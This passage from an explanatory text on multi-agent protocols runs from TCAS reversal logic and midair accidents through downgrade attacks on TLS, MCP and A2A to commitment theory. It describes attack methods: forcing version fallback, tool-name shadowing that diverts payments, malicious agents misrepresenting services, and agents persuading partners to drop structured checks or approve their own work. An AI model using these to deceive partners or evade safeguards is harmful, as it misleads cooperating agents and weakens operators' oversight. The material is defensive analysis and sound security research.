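- The pair can reverse only once per encounter. The initial tie-break doesn't count, and encounters with more than two aircraft are exempt.

The last rule stops the advisories from flipping back and forth, much as a dwell time does for control modes. But if B's crew starts to climb just as the units reverse, the units can't change back.

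### How version 7 could get stuck

Suppose A and B start at the same altitude and both descend at 1,500 feet per minute. Version 7 could fail to reverse the manoeuvre, regardless of which aircraft had the lower address.

If B has the lower address, only B's unit can start the reversal. But it keeps calculating what would happen if its crew began to climb, without checking whether they are climbing. The table shows the vertical separation when the aircraft meet, based on simplified calculations that use the pilot response rates assumed in TCAS.

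| Time left | B's forecast, if its crew obeys now | Result if both keep descending | Result if A gets a reversal now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 590 ft | 0 ft | 510 ft |
| 10 s | 340 ft | 0 ft | 260 ft |
| 5 s | 100 ft | 0 ft | 30 ft |

A reversal would work at ten seconds, but B's forecast still looks safe then. By the time the forecast looks unsafe, A can no longer reverse fast enough.

If A has the lower address, its unit can start the reversal, and the unit's calculation doesn't assume that B will climb. But *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a guide for pilots from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes another obstacle. Version 7 would not reverse an advisory if two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other, as aircraft descending side by side do.

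### Two accidents

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing through about 37,000 feet near Yaizu, Japan, while a DC-10 from the same airline cruised at that altitude. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission (2002) found that air traffic control had mixed up the two aircraft and told the 747 to descend. TCAS then told the 747 to climb, but its pilot continued to descend, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001). The DC-10's crew followed their own TCAS advisory to descend.

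Successive radar readings, five seconds apart, put the 747 at 37,100 feet, the DC-10 at 36,900, the 747 at 36,700, the DC-10 at 36,600 and the 747 at 36,200. Both crews swerved at the last moment, and the aircraft missed each other. The manoeuvres injured 100 people on the 747.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller in the control room noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs what followed. At 21:34:56, TCAS told the 757's crew to descend, and they did. It told the Tupolev's crew to climb, but they continued to descend. Fourteen seconds later, TCAS told the 757's crew to descend faster. Eight seconds before impact, it told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster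 while they were still descending. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on board.

The crews in these accidents had instructions from two authorities. BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. But version 7 depended on crews following its advisories, and FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' view that it allowed for no other procedure. The FAA booklet now says that an advisory overrides a controller's instruction. EUROCONTROL's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) still calls following the advisory the most important lesson of the Japanese accident.

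According to the BFU, the immediate causes of the Überlingen collision were the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against their advisory. EUROCONTROL considers the flaw in the reversal rules a contributory factor in both accidents. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar write in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (2006) that a reversal might have prevented both.

### How often the flaw mattered

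Zeitlin and colleagues counted 12 known incidents of this kind since the end of 2000, including encounters in which only one aircraft had a working TCAS. In monitoring around Boston, most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly to their advisories, and a relatively high share moved the wrong way.

To estimate the danger, Zeitlin and colleagues started with one large European airline, which had two such incidents between two TCAS aircraft in 14 months of flying. That is about 4.7 per million flight hours. They estimated that 0.46 percent of such incidents would end in a collision. With 12.5 million flight hours a year in Europe, this gives

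$$4.7\times10^{-6} \times 0.0046 \times 12.5\times10^{6} \approx 0.27 \text{ collisions per year},$$

or about one every four years.

The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on two incidents. Even if the 0.46 percent is exactly right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the incident rate corresponds to between one collision in 30 years and about one a year. The central estimate was still well above the rate aviation authorities accept for a catastrophic failure.

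### The repairs in version 7.1

Version 7.1 made two changes to the reversal rules. First, each unit now monitors its own aircraft's vertical speed. If the crew isn't following the advisory, the unit predicts the aircraft's path from the measured speed instead of assuming that they will comply. If B has the lower address in the example, its unit now predicts that both aircraft will keep descending, so it starts a reversal, and A's crew hears "Climb, climb NOW".

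The second change relaxed the requirement for vertical separation. If A has the lower address, its unit can now start the reversal even though the aircraft are at almost the same altitude.

The engineers also tried checking for disobedience earlier, in a window of 8 to 10 seconds instead of 10 to 15. Chludzinski reports that the package containing this change helped in some encounters but caused problems in significantly more, so they dropped it. They also withdrew a change meant to prevent harmful reversals when both crews obeyed, because it unexpectedly made matters worse in that situation.

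Version 7.1 also replaced a confusing message. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. The new message, "Level off, level off", requires a larger change in vertical speed, which in some simulated encounters also helped the unit detect sooner that a crew wasn't responding.

### Does the new version help?

Engineers test TCAS on millions of simulated encounters and count near-collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The risk ratio compares the results with and without TCAS:

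$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near-collision with TCAS})}{P(\text{near-collision without TCAS})}.$$

A ratio of 10 percent means TCAS reduces near-collisions by 90 percent. The table shows the ratios when one crew obeys its advisories and the other ignores them.

| Simulated airspace | Two old units | One old, one new | Two new units |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, older model | 9.7% | 9.4% | 8.1% |
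| Europe | 23.1% | 21.7% | 20.2% |
| US, 2008 model | 9.85% | 9.69% | 9.61% |

The first two rows come from Zeitlin and colleagues, who tested only the new reversal rules. The third comes from *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, in which Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) tested the whole new version and found a much smaller improvement. They point out that aircraft flew level more often in their US encounters than in the European model, which makes the US encounters easier for TCAS to handle.

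In all three rows, a mixed pair does better than two old units. Airlines could therefore upgrade one aircraft at a time without creating a dangerous mixed state like the one in the corridor. The old and new versions can use the same coordination messages, and a unit with the higher address can follow a reversal whichever version it runs.

The benefit was larger in a model built around the flaw, where the new reversal rules cut near-collisions by 46 percent when one crew didn't respond. The reduction was about 50 percent at most altitudes, but only 24 percent in the lowest layer. Advisories at low altitude come only 15 to 20 seconds before the aircraft meet, which leaves little time to notice that a crew isn't obeying and then reverse. In the same model, the rules cut near-collisions by only about 10 percent when crews responded slowly.

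### When obedience looks like disobedience

TCAS version 7.1 can also cause near-collisions that version 7 would have avoided. Chludzinski analysed 8.4 million simulated encounters designed to stress-test TCAS. When one crew ignored its advisories, version 7.1 prevented 648 near-collisions that occurred under version 7 but caused 40 others. When both crews obeyed, it prevented none and caused 23.

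In most of those 23 cases, TCAS told a crew climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute to go the other way. The crew obeyed, but the aircraft took time to change direction, and the altitude tracking lagged behind. The two aircraft therefore still appeared to be moving in the same direction, and TCAS ordered an unnecessary reversal. Chludzinski considered these cases no cause for alarm because nearly all combined extreme speeds with an unusual type of altitude equipment.

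Any agent that checks whether its partner is keeping an agreement has to allow for the same kind of delay. If it gives up on the partner too soon, it may abandon an agreement that was about to work, but if it waits too long, it may not have time to make another.

In a European simulation, Zeitlin and colleagues found that keeping the old rules would be safer only if pilots followed more than about 99 percent of their advisories. The Boston results suggest that real crews follow far fewer. European rules required aircraft with version 7 to upgrade by 1 December 2015.

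### ACAS X

TCAS chooses advisories using rules that engineers wrote by hand, and changing a rule to fix one kind of encounter often makes another worse. Its successor, ACAS X, instead uses tables that a computer calculates in advance. Engineers give the computer a model of how aircraft and pilots may behave, and assign penalties to near-collisions, alerts and reversals. The computer works out which advisory has the lowest expected total penalty in each situation.

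A reversal can confuse a crew and takes time to carry out. ACAS X issues one when the expected reduction in collision risk outweighs these drawbacks. Its model treats the pilot's reaction time as uncertain, so the calculation doesn't depend on every crew responding after the same delay.

Standards bodies in the United States and Europe published the specification for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018. ACAS Xa can coordinate with existing TCAS units because both systems exchange messages about which aircraft should go up and which should go down. The two units can choose their advisories by different methods as long as they interpret these messages in the same way.

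## Negotiating which protocol to use

TCAS and ACAS X units can coordinate because engineers fixed the meaning of their messages in advance. AI agents from different developers may share several protocols, several versions of one protocol, or none. They have to settle which one to use before they can agree on anything else.

### Choosing a common version

In the simplest kind of version negotiation, each side lists the versions it supports, and they use the newest one on both lists. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the two sets of versions, the choice is

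$$v = \max(S_A \cap S_B).$$

An agent that supports versions 1, 2 and 3 would use version 3 with a server that supports 2, 3 and 4. If the agent and server share no version, they can't work together.

### How an outsider can force a weak version

Suppose version 2 has a flaw that lets outsiders read the messages. In a downgrade attack, an attacker who controls the link deletes "3" from the agent's list before it reaches the server. The server receives only 1 and 2, so it picks 2. Both sides have followed the procedure correctly, and neither detects that the other supports version 3.

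Sometimes an attacker can force the use of an older protocol version just by blocking messages. Web browsers used to retry with an older version when a connection failed, because some old servers didn't work with newer ones. In the POODLE attack of 2014, an attacker could block connections until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, which was then 18 years old, and exploit a flaw in it to recover secrets such as login cookies.

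TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, guards against downgrades by making both sides check that they saw the same negotiation. In simplified form, TLS 1.3 works like this:

1. The client sends the versions and encryption methods it supports, along with a random number and its half of a key exchange.
2. The server replies with its choices, its own random number and its half of the key exchange.
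3. The server signs a hash of the whole conversation so far, using the private key that belongs to its certificate.
4. Each side sends a code computed from the new shared key and the conversation.

If an attacker deletes the strongest encryption method from the client's list, the server receives a different list from the one the client sent. The server's signature then doesn't match what the client sent, so the client ends the connection. The attacker can't forge a matching signature without the server's private key.

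In TLS 1.2, the server's signature didn't cover the choice of encryption method. Only the codes exchanged at the end of the handshake did, and they depended on the keys the two sides had just agreed on. In the Logjam attack of 2015, an attacker could switch the connection to keys weak enough to break in minutes or less, then forge the codes.

An attacker might therefore try to push a TLS 1.3 client back to TLS 1.2. To prevent this, a server that supports 1.3 puts a fixed marker in its random number whenever it agrees to an older version. A client that offered 1.3 ends the connection when it sees the marker. The attacker can't remove the marker, because the TLS 1.2 signature covers the random number. One old method of key exchange has no such signature, so an attacker could remove the marker there.

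These checks detect tampering, but the attacker can still block the connection. They also don't protect a client that retries with a shorter list after a failure.

### Versions in MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI agents to tools and data. The project reports that developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In earlier versions, the client and server agreed on a protocol version in a handshake at the start of each session. *Versioning and Compatibility* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that the July 2026 version has no such handshake. Each request names its protocol version, and the server accepts or rejects each request separately. If the server rejects the version, it returns a list of those it supports so the client can try again.

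This works much like the version stamps on network packets, and it lets one server handle old and new clients at the same time. As with packets, a negotiation that takes several messages still needs to use the same version throughout.

| | Server supports only the new style | Server supports both | Server supports only the old style |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Client supports only the new style** | works | works | fails |
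| **Client supports both** | works | works | works |
| **Client supports only the old style** | fails | works | works |

When a new client contacts an old server, the failure may not be obvious, because the server might carry out the request according to its old meaning instead of rejecting it.

A client that supports both styles sends a new-style request to find out which kind of server it has reached. If it doesn't recognise the reply, it assumes the server is old. When the server is a program running on the same machine, the client also assumes this if no reply arrives within the time limit. Like the browsers' retries, this lets anyone who can block or alter the reply push the client back to the old style. TLS keeps outsiders from altering remote traffic, but a gateway that decrypts the traffic could still do so. The harm would depend on which protections the old version lacks.

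Developers can prevent this fallback. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* lists three settings for clients written in TypeScript. By default, the client always uses the old handshake. With "auto", it tries the new style and may fall back, and with a pinned version it never falls back. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a client set to "auto" can't fall back if the developer removes the old versions from its list.

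Version 1.0 of Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to hand tasks to one another, takes a similar approach. The client names a version in each request, and the receiving agent returns an error if it doesn't support that version. If a request names no version, the receiving agent assumes 0.3. Someone who can remove the version field could therefore change how the agent interprets the request.

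### Agents that vote on their own rules

MCP's developers write each new version of the protocol, and agents only choose among these versions. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) describes how agents can change the rules of a protocol while they are using it.

In his example, six agents share a computer processor, and a seventh, the chair, decides who uses it next. The rules for sharing are the main protocol, at level 0. At level 1, the agents vote on the sharing rules by following a meta-protocol, a protocol for changing another protocol. At level 2, they vote on the rules for level 1, such as how large a majority a change needs. A designer can add more levels, but the agents can't change the rules of the top level.

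The designer also decides which rules are open to change and what the options are. In the example, the agents can choose among four ways to pick the next user, three limits on consecutive turns, and two rules about which programs a user may run. That makes $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ possible versions of the main protocol.

A transition protocol governs how agents move from using the rules to voting on them. One agent proposes a change and another has to second it. The change then takes effect immediately unless someone objects, in which case the agents debate it and then vote. The chair can't make proposals, and nobody can start a vote while another is under way at the same level. Agents that have been caught breaking the rules lose their vote.

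Artikis distinguishes between having the power to propose a change and having permission to propose it. A proposal from an agent without the power has no effect. For instance, no agent has the power to propose giving priority to users who request a certain type of program but letting them run any type when their turn comes. If an agent has the power but not the permission, its proposal still counts, but the agent may face a penalty.

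To have permission, an agent needs the power, and the new version $p'$ also has to satisfy a condition relative to the current version $p$. One form of the condition is

$$d(p, p') \le D \ \wedge\ \big(U(p') \ge U_{\min} \ \vee\ U(p') > U(p)\big).$$

Here $d$ measures how different the two versions are, and $U$ is the expected benefit to the group, based for example on average waiting times. $D$ and $U_{\min}$ are the limits on difference and benefit. $D$ is meant to favour gradual change, but it applies to each step separately, so the agents can still reach a very different version in several small steps.

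### Winning one vote in order to win another

Artikis describes a run in which agents 1, 2, 3 and 5 request the processor, in that order. The rule is first come, first served, so agent 1 should be next. Agents 3 and 5 would do better if the chair picked at random, but changing the sharing rules requires a 75 percent majority.

The agents first propose that a simple majority should be enough. This level 2 vote needs 75 percent, and it passes by five votes to one. Agent 5 then proposes random selection. It lacks permission to do so because the expected benefit to the group is too low, so it loses its vote as a penalty. The proposal still passes by three votes to two, which would not have been enough under the 75 percent rule. The chair then gives the processor to agent 3.

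The limit on expected benefit was supposed to discourage changes like this one, but agent 5 lost only a vote that its side didn't need when it broke the limit. To rule out such changes, the designer would have to deny agents the power to propose them. The designer would also have to protect the rule that sets the size of the majority, because once the agents have weakened that rule, they can weaken every other one.

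### Whether work has to stop during a vote

In *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011), Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio describe an earlier version of Artikis's framework as suspending the main activity while agents change its rules. They propose letting agents change the rules without a pause. Their proposal was part of a doctoral project, and they hadn't yet worked out who should be allowed to make changes.

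Artikis's 2010 paper doesn't explicitly require a pause, but one occurs in its example. The processor is free and four agents are waiting for it, yet the chair doesn't assign it until both votes are over. By then, agent 1 has lost the advantage of being first in line. A pause can therefore affect who gains from the change, and any two agents able to propose and second a change can bring about a pause.

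If agents keep working during a change, they can end up under a mix of old and new rules. Artikis cites research by Serban and Minsky on systems in which many separate devices enforce the rules. A new rule reaches these devices at different times, so for a while they enforce different versions, which would cause crashes in the corridor.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate the debate from the switch. While the agents debate and vote, the old rule still applies to everyone, so they can safely keep working under it. They need to stop only during the switch, and only if a mixed state would be dangerous. In the example, the chair could have kept assigning the processor under the old rule until the result was in, and agent 1 would have had its turn.

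### Protocols agreed in conversation

Artikis's agents choose among options that a designer has listed, but agents built on language models can write their own protocols. With the Agora protocol, agents negotiate in ordinary language and record the result in a "protocol document", which other agents can reuse even if they have had no contact with the agents that wrote it. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) has one layer for checking identities, a meta-protocol layer in which agents negotiate how to communicate, and a third layer for the task. Two ANP agents could decide in the meta-protocol layer to use Agora.

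*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) assessed MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP for twelve weaknesses. It rated the likelihood and impact of each from the protocols' designs, without data on real incidents. Two of the weaknesses concern what happens after an update.

| Protocol | Protection against a return to an old version | What happens to old permissions |
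|---|---|---|
| MCP | no required version pinning or signing | nothing forces servers to revoke old access tokens |
| A2A | operators have to manage rollbacks themselves | agents can replace tokens but don't have to |
| Agora | agents may accept outdated protocol documents | delegated roles last until an agent revokes them |
| ANP | version hints, which agents may ignore | some credentials stay valid, but identity checks limit their use |

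Anbiaee and colleagues did this work before MCP's July 2026 revision. A client can now pin the version of MCP, but that doesn't pin the software behind a tool. A server could go back to a faulty older release of its tool while using the newest version of MCP.

They also concluded that an attacker could change the terms agents negotiate in Agora undetected, because nothing requires the agents to protect those terms. Agents could use the remedy from TLS and each sign a hash of the whole negotiation together with the final document. An outsider's changes would then show up as a mismatch.

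Signatures don't help when the other party is the one pushing for worse terms. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, a survey with no experiments, Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) describe an agent that persuades its partner to replace structured messages with free text, supposedly for compatibility. Free text is harder to check automatically. They warn that agents may bargain away safeguards to reach agreement. The two agents' records of such a negotiation would match because both accepted the terms, so comparing the records wouldn't reveal the problem.

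### What the experiments found

Anbiaee and colleagues tested one weakness of MCP by setting up two servers, one of them an attacker's, that offered a payment tool with the same name. When the client took the first tool on its list, either all or none of 100 payment requests went to the attacker, depending on the list's order. When the attacker copied the genuine tool's description and the client broke ties at random, 52 of 100 went to the attacker. A simple program made these choices, so the figures don't measure how often a language model would be fooled. The test does show that a client can agree on a protocol version with a server and still be dealing with the wrong server.

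In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with teams of language-model agents using A2A, ANP or a third protocol called BCS. They wrote 975 simulated business tasks, each in an honest version and a version with one malicious participant, and ran them with three models. The malicious participant had no special access, but it might, for example, exaggerate what its service could do or get others to reuse a result that was no longer valid.

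One group of attacks exploited the gap between what an agent advertised and what it delivered, including cases where limits on a service were lost when one agent handed work to another. With A2A, at least 97 percent of these attacks succeeded at the protocol step they targeted. Of those, 81 to 83 percent also affected the task's outcome. In the rest, a later agent usually had the chance to check the information before acting on it.

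Liu and colleagues then added a guard that checked whether each message or result was valid for its proposed use. On finance tasks with one of the models, the guard cut the attacks' success rate at the protocol step from 86 to 54 percent. The share of successful attacks that affected the outcome fell from 66 to 31 percent. The guard also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. The same model that ran the agents judged some of these outcomes, which may have introduced errors.

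### Rules that no negotiation can change

A more direct way to stop agents from bargaining away safeguards is to put some rules beyond negotiation. Correa de Sá and colleagues include this in their design for short-lived agreements, where every interface the agents negotiate has to satisfy a fixed set of constraints. For version negotiation, if $F$ is the set of acceptable versions, the choice becomes

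$$v = \max(S_A \cap S_B \cap F).$$

If no version is in all three sets, the agents don't connect. A separate program should enforce $F$, because a language model that enforces its own limits might be talked out of them. This protects an agent from a dishonest partner as well as from an outsider. Wibowo and Polyzos describe such minimum standards as unexplored for agents that negotiate their own protocols. Artikis's limits on the power to propose are an early version of the idea, but he didn't test them on agents that argue in ordinary language.

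MPAC, the protocol for agents with different owners, also has some rules that agents can't negotiate. When its coordinator reports overlapping plans for the same files, each agent can accept or dispute the report, but only certain participants, such as an arbiter, can settle the conflict. The session's policy determines who can be an arbiter, because in early drafts an agent could appoint itself and approve its own solution. If nobody settles the conflict in time, the coordinator blocks further changes to the disputed files. Qian and colleagues wrote 66 tests of whether agents can get around rules like these, for example by leaving out an optional field. The tests don't measure whether the rules lead to good decisions.

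Fixed rules protect only what they cover. A rule that all messages must be encrypted doesn't stop two agents from agreeing to skip a safety review. A rule that a reviewer must approve each change does little good if the agents can assign the author of a change to review it. The fixed set therefore has to include the rules on who holds which role and how the other rules can change.

The fallback needs protection too. In the design by Correa de Sá and colleagues, agents that can't resolve their misunderstandings within a set number of rounds may fall back on a small core language agreed in advance. A dishonest agent could trigger this by stalling. That would be harmless if the core were at least as safe as anything the agents might have negotiated, but the browsers' fallback, SSL 3.0, was less safe than other protocols they could have negotiated.

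### When the fixed rules are wrong

Suppose a fixed rule requires agents to sign messages with a particular method, and researchers then find a way to forge those signatures. Every agent that obeys the rule is now vulnerable, and has to turn down any partner that suggests a better method. The agents can't vote to fix the problem, because they aren't allowed to change the rule.

Fixed limits can also block changes that nobody meant to prevent. Artikis warns that badly chosen limits on difference and expected benefit might never permit agents to move from most versions of the rules to any other. His software can search for such versions before the agents start work. In MPAC, blocking the disputed files prevents a bad edit, but it could also delay an urgent repair. Qian and colleagues therefore require a way to refer certain kinds of conflict to a person.

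Designers can avoid some of these problems by fixing a minimum instead of an exact choice. A rule such as "version 3 or later" lets agents move to version 4 without anyone changing the rule. For the other problems, someone outside the negotiation has to be able to correct the rules, for example through an update that several owners must sign. Attackers would then have a reason to target the owners or their signing keys.

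Correcting a fixed rule is itself a transition. If some owners ban the broken signing method while others still require it, the two groups' agents can no longer work together. The owners could first allow both the broken method and its replacement, then ban the broken one later, as in the Prepare and Activate steps for changing a data format. But as long as agents accept the broken method, attackers can forge signatures with it. The owners have to decide how long to accept that risk before they cut off any agents that haven't been updated.

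## Rules for withdrawing from a commitment

An agent that can't get an agreement changed may want to leave it. By then, its partners may have turned down other work or spent money because of its promise. Rules for withdrawal determine when an agent may leave, whom it has to tell, and what it owes.

### Giving notice before giving up

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes two drivers. A leads the way to B's home, and B follows until B recognises the route. Each intends to play their part as long as the other does, but this isn't enough to keep them together. If A realises that A doesn't know where B lives, nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding away. If B recognises the road, B can pull over to enjoy the scenery without telling A. The convoy can also break up through a misunderstanding. When A makes an unexpected turn, B may wrongly conclude that A is lost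 and make other plans.

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, address this problem with a theory of joint intentions. An agent that privately concludes that a shared goal is achieved, impossible or pointless may stop working towards it, but it must then make its conclusion known to the team. Levesque and colleagues had earlier defined a "weak goal", which is all that team members can safely assume about each other. For agent $x$ and shared goal $p$,

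$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{WG}_x(p) \equiv\ &(\neg B_x\,p \wedge G_x\,\Diamond p)\\
\vee\ &(B_x\,p \wedge G_x\,\Diamond M p)\\
\vee\ &(B_x\,\Box\neg p \wedge G_x\,\Diamond M\Box\neg p).
\end{aligned}
$$

$B_x$ means that $x$ believes something, and $G_x$ means that $x$ has it as a goal. $M$ means mutual belief, which is like common knowledge except that the belief may be false. In the first line, the agent is still pursuing $p$. In the second and third, it believes $p$ is achieved or impossible, and its goal is now to make that mutually believed. The 1991 version adds a similar case for a goal that has become pointless.

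An agent may not withdraw from a commitment just because it suspects that its partner has. If suspicion were enough, a convoy, for example, would break up at the first unexpected turn. The agent can reasonably continue because its partner has a duty to tell it if the work is futile.

Agents can't reach mutual belief over an unreliable link, just as the two generals couldn't reach common knowledge. This is a practical weakness in the theory, because Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach mutual belief, though they suggest an expiry date as one solution. In practice, a team could accept an acknowledgement from each partner and set a date after which the commitment lapses.

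### Commitments and conventions

*Commitments and conventions* (Jennings, 1993) separates commitments from conventions, which the theory of joint intentions combines. A commitment is a pledge to do something. A convention sets out when an agent should reconsider its commitments and what it should do then, including whom to tell. A designer can therefore change the convention without changing the commitments.

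One of his sample conventions is for agents whose network can carry few messages:

| Why the agent ends its commitment | Whom it tells |
|---|---|
| it has achieved the goal | all agents with related commitments |
| the goal is impossible or pointless | agents that can't succeed without its work, and, if the network has room, agents that would only have benefited from it |

Joint commitments need a stricter convention. An agent must tell the whole team if it gives up the shared goal or decides to pursue it alone. When an agent learns that a partner has dropped out, it must check whether the joint work is still possible.

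Reconsidering commitments too often wastes time. Jennings cites experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans outperformed those that sometimes did, and the most cautious agents performed worst. More sophisticated conventions became more useful when the environment changed quickly.

Partners also need to know which convention applies. Suppose a team replaces "tell everyone" with "tell only those who can't succeed without you". An agent that hasn't heard about the change will assume a silent partner is still working, but a partner that has adopted the new convention may have already stopped. The team is then in a mixed state even though nobody has changed what they promised to do.

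### What happens when one agent drops out

Suppose two agents respond to an alarm on a power network. One, the monitor, checks whether the fault persists, while the other, the locator, begins an hour-long search for the faulty part. After ten minutes, the monitor discovers that the alarm was false.

| | Monitor leaves silently | Monitor gives notice |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 10 | it stops | it stops and sends a message |
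| Minute 11 | locator keeps searching | locator receives the message and stops |
| Minute 60 | locator finishes a useless search | locator has had 49 minutes for other work |
| Locator's wasted time | 50 minutes | 1 minute |

Giving notice saves the most time when the work fails early. If the monitor discovered the false alarm at minute 55, silence would waste only five minutes. It can be worse if the locator leaves silently, because a monitor instructed to continue until the locator reports would never stop.

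*Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* (Jennings) compares three kinds of agent teams that diagnosed faults in an electricity network. In the first, agents that gave up on the joint work told their partners, and in the second, they left silently. In the third, agents shared information but made no joint commitments. The teams that gave notice worked together much better than the other two, especially when joint plans often failed, and needed almost no extra processing to coordinate.

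The third kind of team shows why sharing useful results isn't enough. An agent that found it lacked the data for a diagnosis had no result to share, so its partners kept working. Agents that made joint commitments started later because they had to agree on a plan first. They started at time step 19, compared with step 7 for the first agent in the third kind of team. When messages took 15 steps to arrive instead of one, these agents didn't start until step 131.

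### Who may end a promise

Joint intentions depend on what agents believe and want, which outsiders can't easily check. Marengo and colleagues point out that agents can use social commitments, a debtor's promises to a creditor, without inspecting each other's mental states, which suits agents with different owners. Researchers had been developing the idea for about twenty years when Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, reviewed its history. They commonly distinguish six operations:

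| Operation | Who performs it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| create | debtor | the debtor takes on the commitment |
| discharge | debtor | the debtor fulfils it |
| cancel | debtor | the debtor withdraws without fulfilling it |
| release | creditor | the creditor frees the debtor |
| delegate | debtor | another agent becomes the debtor |
| assign | creditor | another agent becomes the creditor |

The debtor creates the commitment, usually after negotiating with the creditor, as Dang, Shrotri and Huhns note in *Distributed Coordination of an Agent Society*. They add that some commitments have no clearly identifiable creditor. A robot's duty to keep right has none, for example, so no single agent can release the robot from it.

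Cancelling or delegating a commitment without the creditor's agreement can harm the creditor. An agreement can therefore require a debtor that cancels to pay compensation or make a replacement promise. If the debtor delegates, the agreement should specify whether the new debtor has to accept first, and whether the original debtor is still responsible if the new one fails. A ledger like the one in collaboration contracts can record which of these happened.

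### When messages cross

A debtor and a creditor can follow the same rules and still disagree about whether a commitment stands. Suppose a supplier promises to ship goods if the buyer pays by Friday. On Thursday, the buyer sends payment and the supplier sends a cancellation, each before receiving the other's message. The buyer then expects the goods, while the supplier thinks it owes only a refund.

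Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh call agents aligned if, whenever a creditor concludes that a commitment stands, its debtor concludes the same. Agents may disagree while messages are in transit, but they need to agree once all the messages have arrived. It is less serious if only the debtor thinks the commitment stands, because the creditor isn't relying on it.

The parties can stay aligned if their conclusion doesn't depend on which message each saw first. In the example, they could agree that a payment overrides a cancellation unless the buyer acknowledged the cancellation before paying. If the link delivers each side's messages in the order sent, both parties see the payment and the acknowledgement in the same order and reach the same conclusion, but the supplier has to keep the goods until the acknowledgement arrives. The parties could instead agree that a cancellation overrides a payment.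 That would also keep them aligned, but the buyer would get a refund instead of the goods.

Repeated messages can cause a different problem. Suppose the supplier sends a promise, hears nothing and sends it again. Meanwhile, the buyer has released the supplier from the first promise. When the second copy arrives, the buyer takes it for a new promise. The supplier receives the release after sending both copies, so it thinks it owes nothing, and the buyer is left waiting for goods that the supplier won't send.

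Numbering the promises prevents this. A release permanently ends the promise whose number it carries, and another copy of the release has no effect. The supplier must give any new promise a new number.

The parties also have to tell each other about events that only one of them sees. If a bank tells the buyer that the payment has gone through, the buyer should tell the supplier, because the supplier's promise is no longer conditional. The supplier should tell the buyer when it has shipped the goods.

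### Paying to leave

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes contracts that either party can leave, without giving a reason, by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. The rest of the contract then no longer applies.

The alternative to a withdrawal penalty is to list the events that change what each party owes. Such a list can become very long because combinations of events also matter. A party may also lie about an event that only it can observe. A penalty avoids both problems because each party decides for itself whether leaving is worth the penalty.

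Suppose a client agrees to pay a carrier 52.50 for a delivery. The carrier can withdraw by paying a penalty of 30, and the client by paying 26.25. Someone else then offers the carrier 100 for a job that takes place at the same time as the delivery, and the client can find another carrier for 60.

| | Client pays, net | Carrier earns, net | Carrier's earnings minus client's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
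| Carrier stays | 52.50 | 52.50 | 0 |
| Carrier withdraws | 60 − 30 = 30 | 100 − 30 = 70 | 40 |

This withdrawal leaves both better off, but a withdrawal can also reduce their combined total. If the carrier's new job pays 95 and the client's replacement costs 100, the carrier still gains by leaving because it keeps 65 after the penalty. The client pays 70, and together they are 5 worse off than if the carrier had stayed.

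Sandholm and Lesser show that the right to leave can make a deal possible when a binding contract can't. In their example, the client's best alternative costs between 0 and 100, and the carrier's best alternative pays between 0 and 110, with every amount equally likely. Without a contract, the client expects to pay 50 and the carrier expects to earn 55, so no binding price suits both. With the price and penalties above, the client's expected cost falls to 44.94 and the carrier's expected income rises to 59.81.

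### Waiting for the other side to leave

These averages already allow for a strategic flaw, which is that each party may stay in the hope that the other will leave first and pay. Suppose the two parties have to announce their decisions at the same time, and both pay if both leave. An honest carrier would leave for any job that pays more than 82.50, which is the price plus its penalty. A strategic carrier also considers the probability $p$ that the client will leave. It withdraws only if its new offer is above

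$$52.50 + \frac{30}{1-p}.$$

When both parties behave strategically, $p$ is 0.205 and the carrier's threshold is 90.24. The client similarly leaves only if its alternative costs less than 20.50, although leaving would save it money whenever the alternative costs less than 26.25.

Suppose the carrier has an offer of 85 and the client has found a replacement for 25. Neither knows about the other's offer, so both stay. If the carrier left, it would earn 55 instead of 52.50, and the client would gain 5 instead of paying 52.50. Together they lose 60 by staying. They could negotiate a cancellation, but the terms would depend on their bargaining power, which the next section covers.

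If one party must announce its decision first, only that party has a reason to wait for the other to leave. The second party can decide honestly if the first stays, and collects the penalty without leaving if the first leaves. Each party therefore wants to go second. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that the parties exchange encrypted decisions and reveal the keys only after both have arrived. This stops either party from changing its decision after seeing the other's, but both may still stay in the hope of collecting a penalty.

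### Switching freely until pickup

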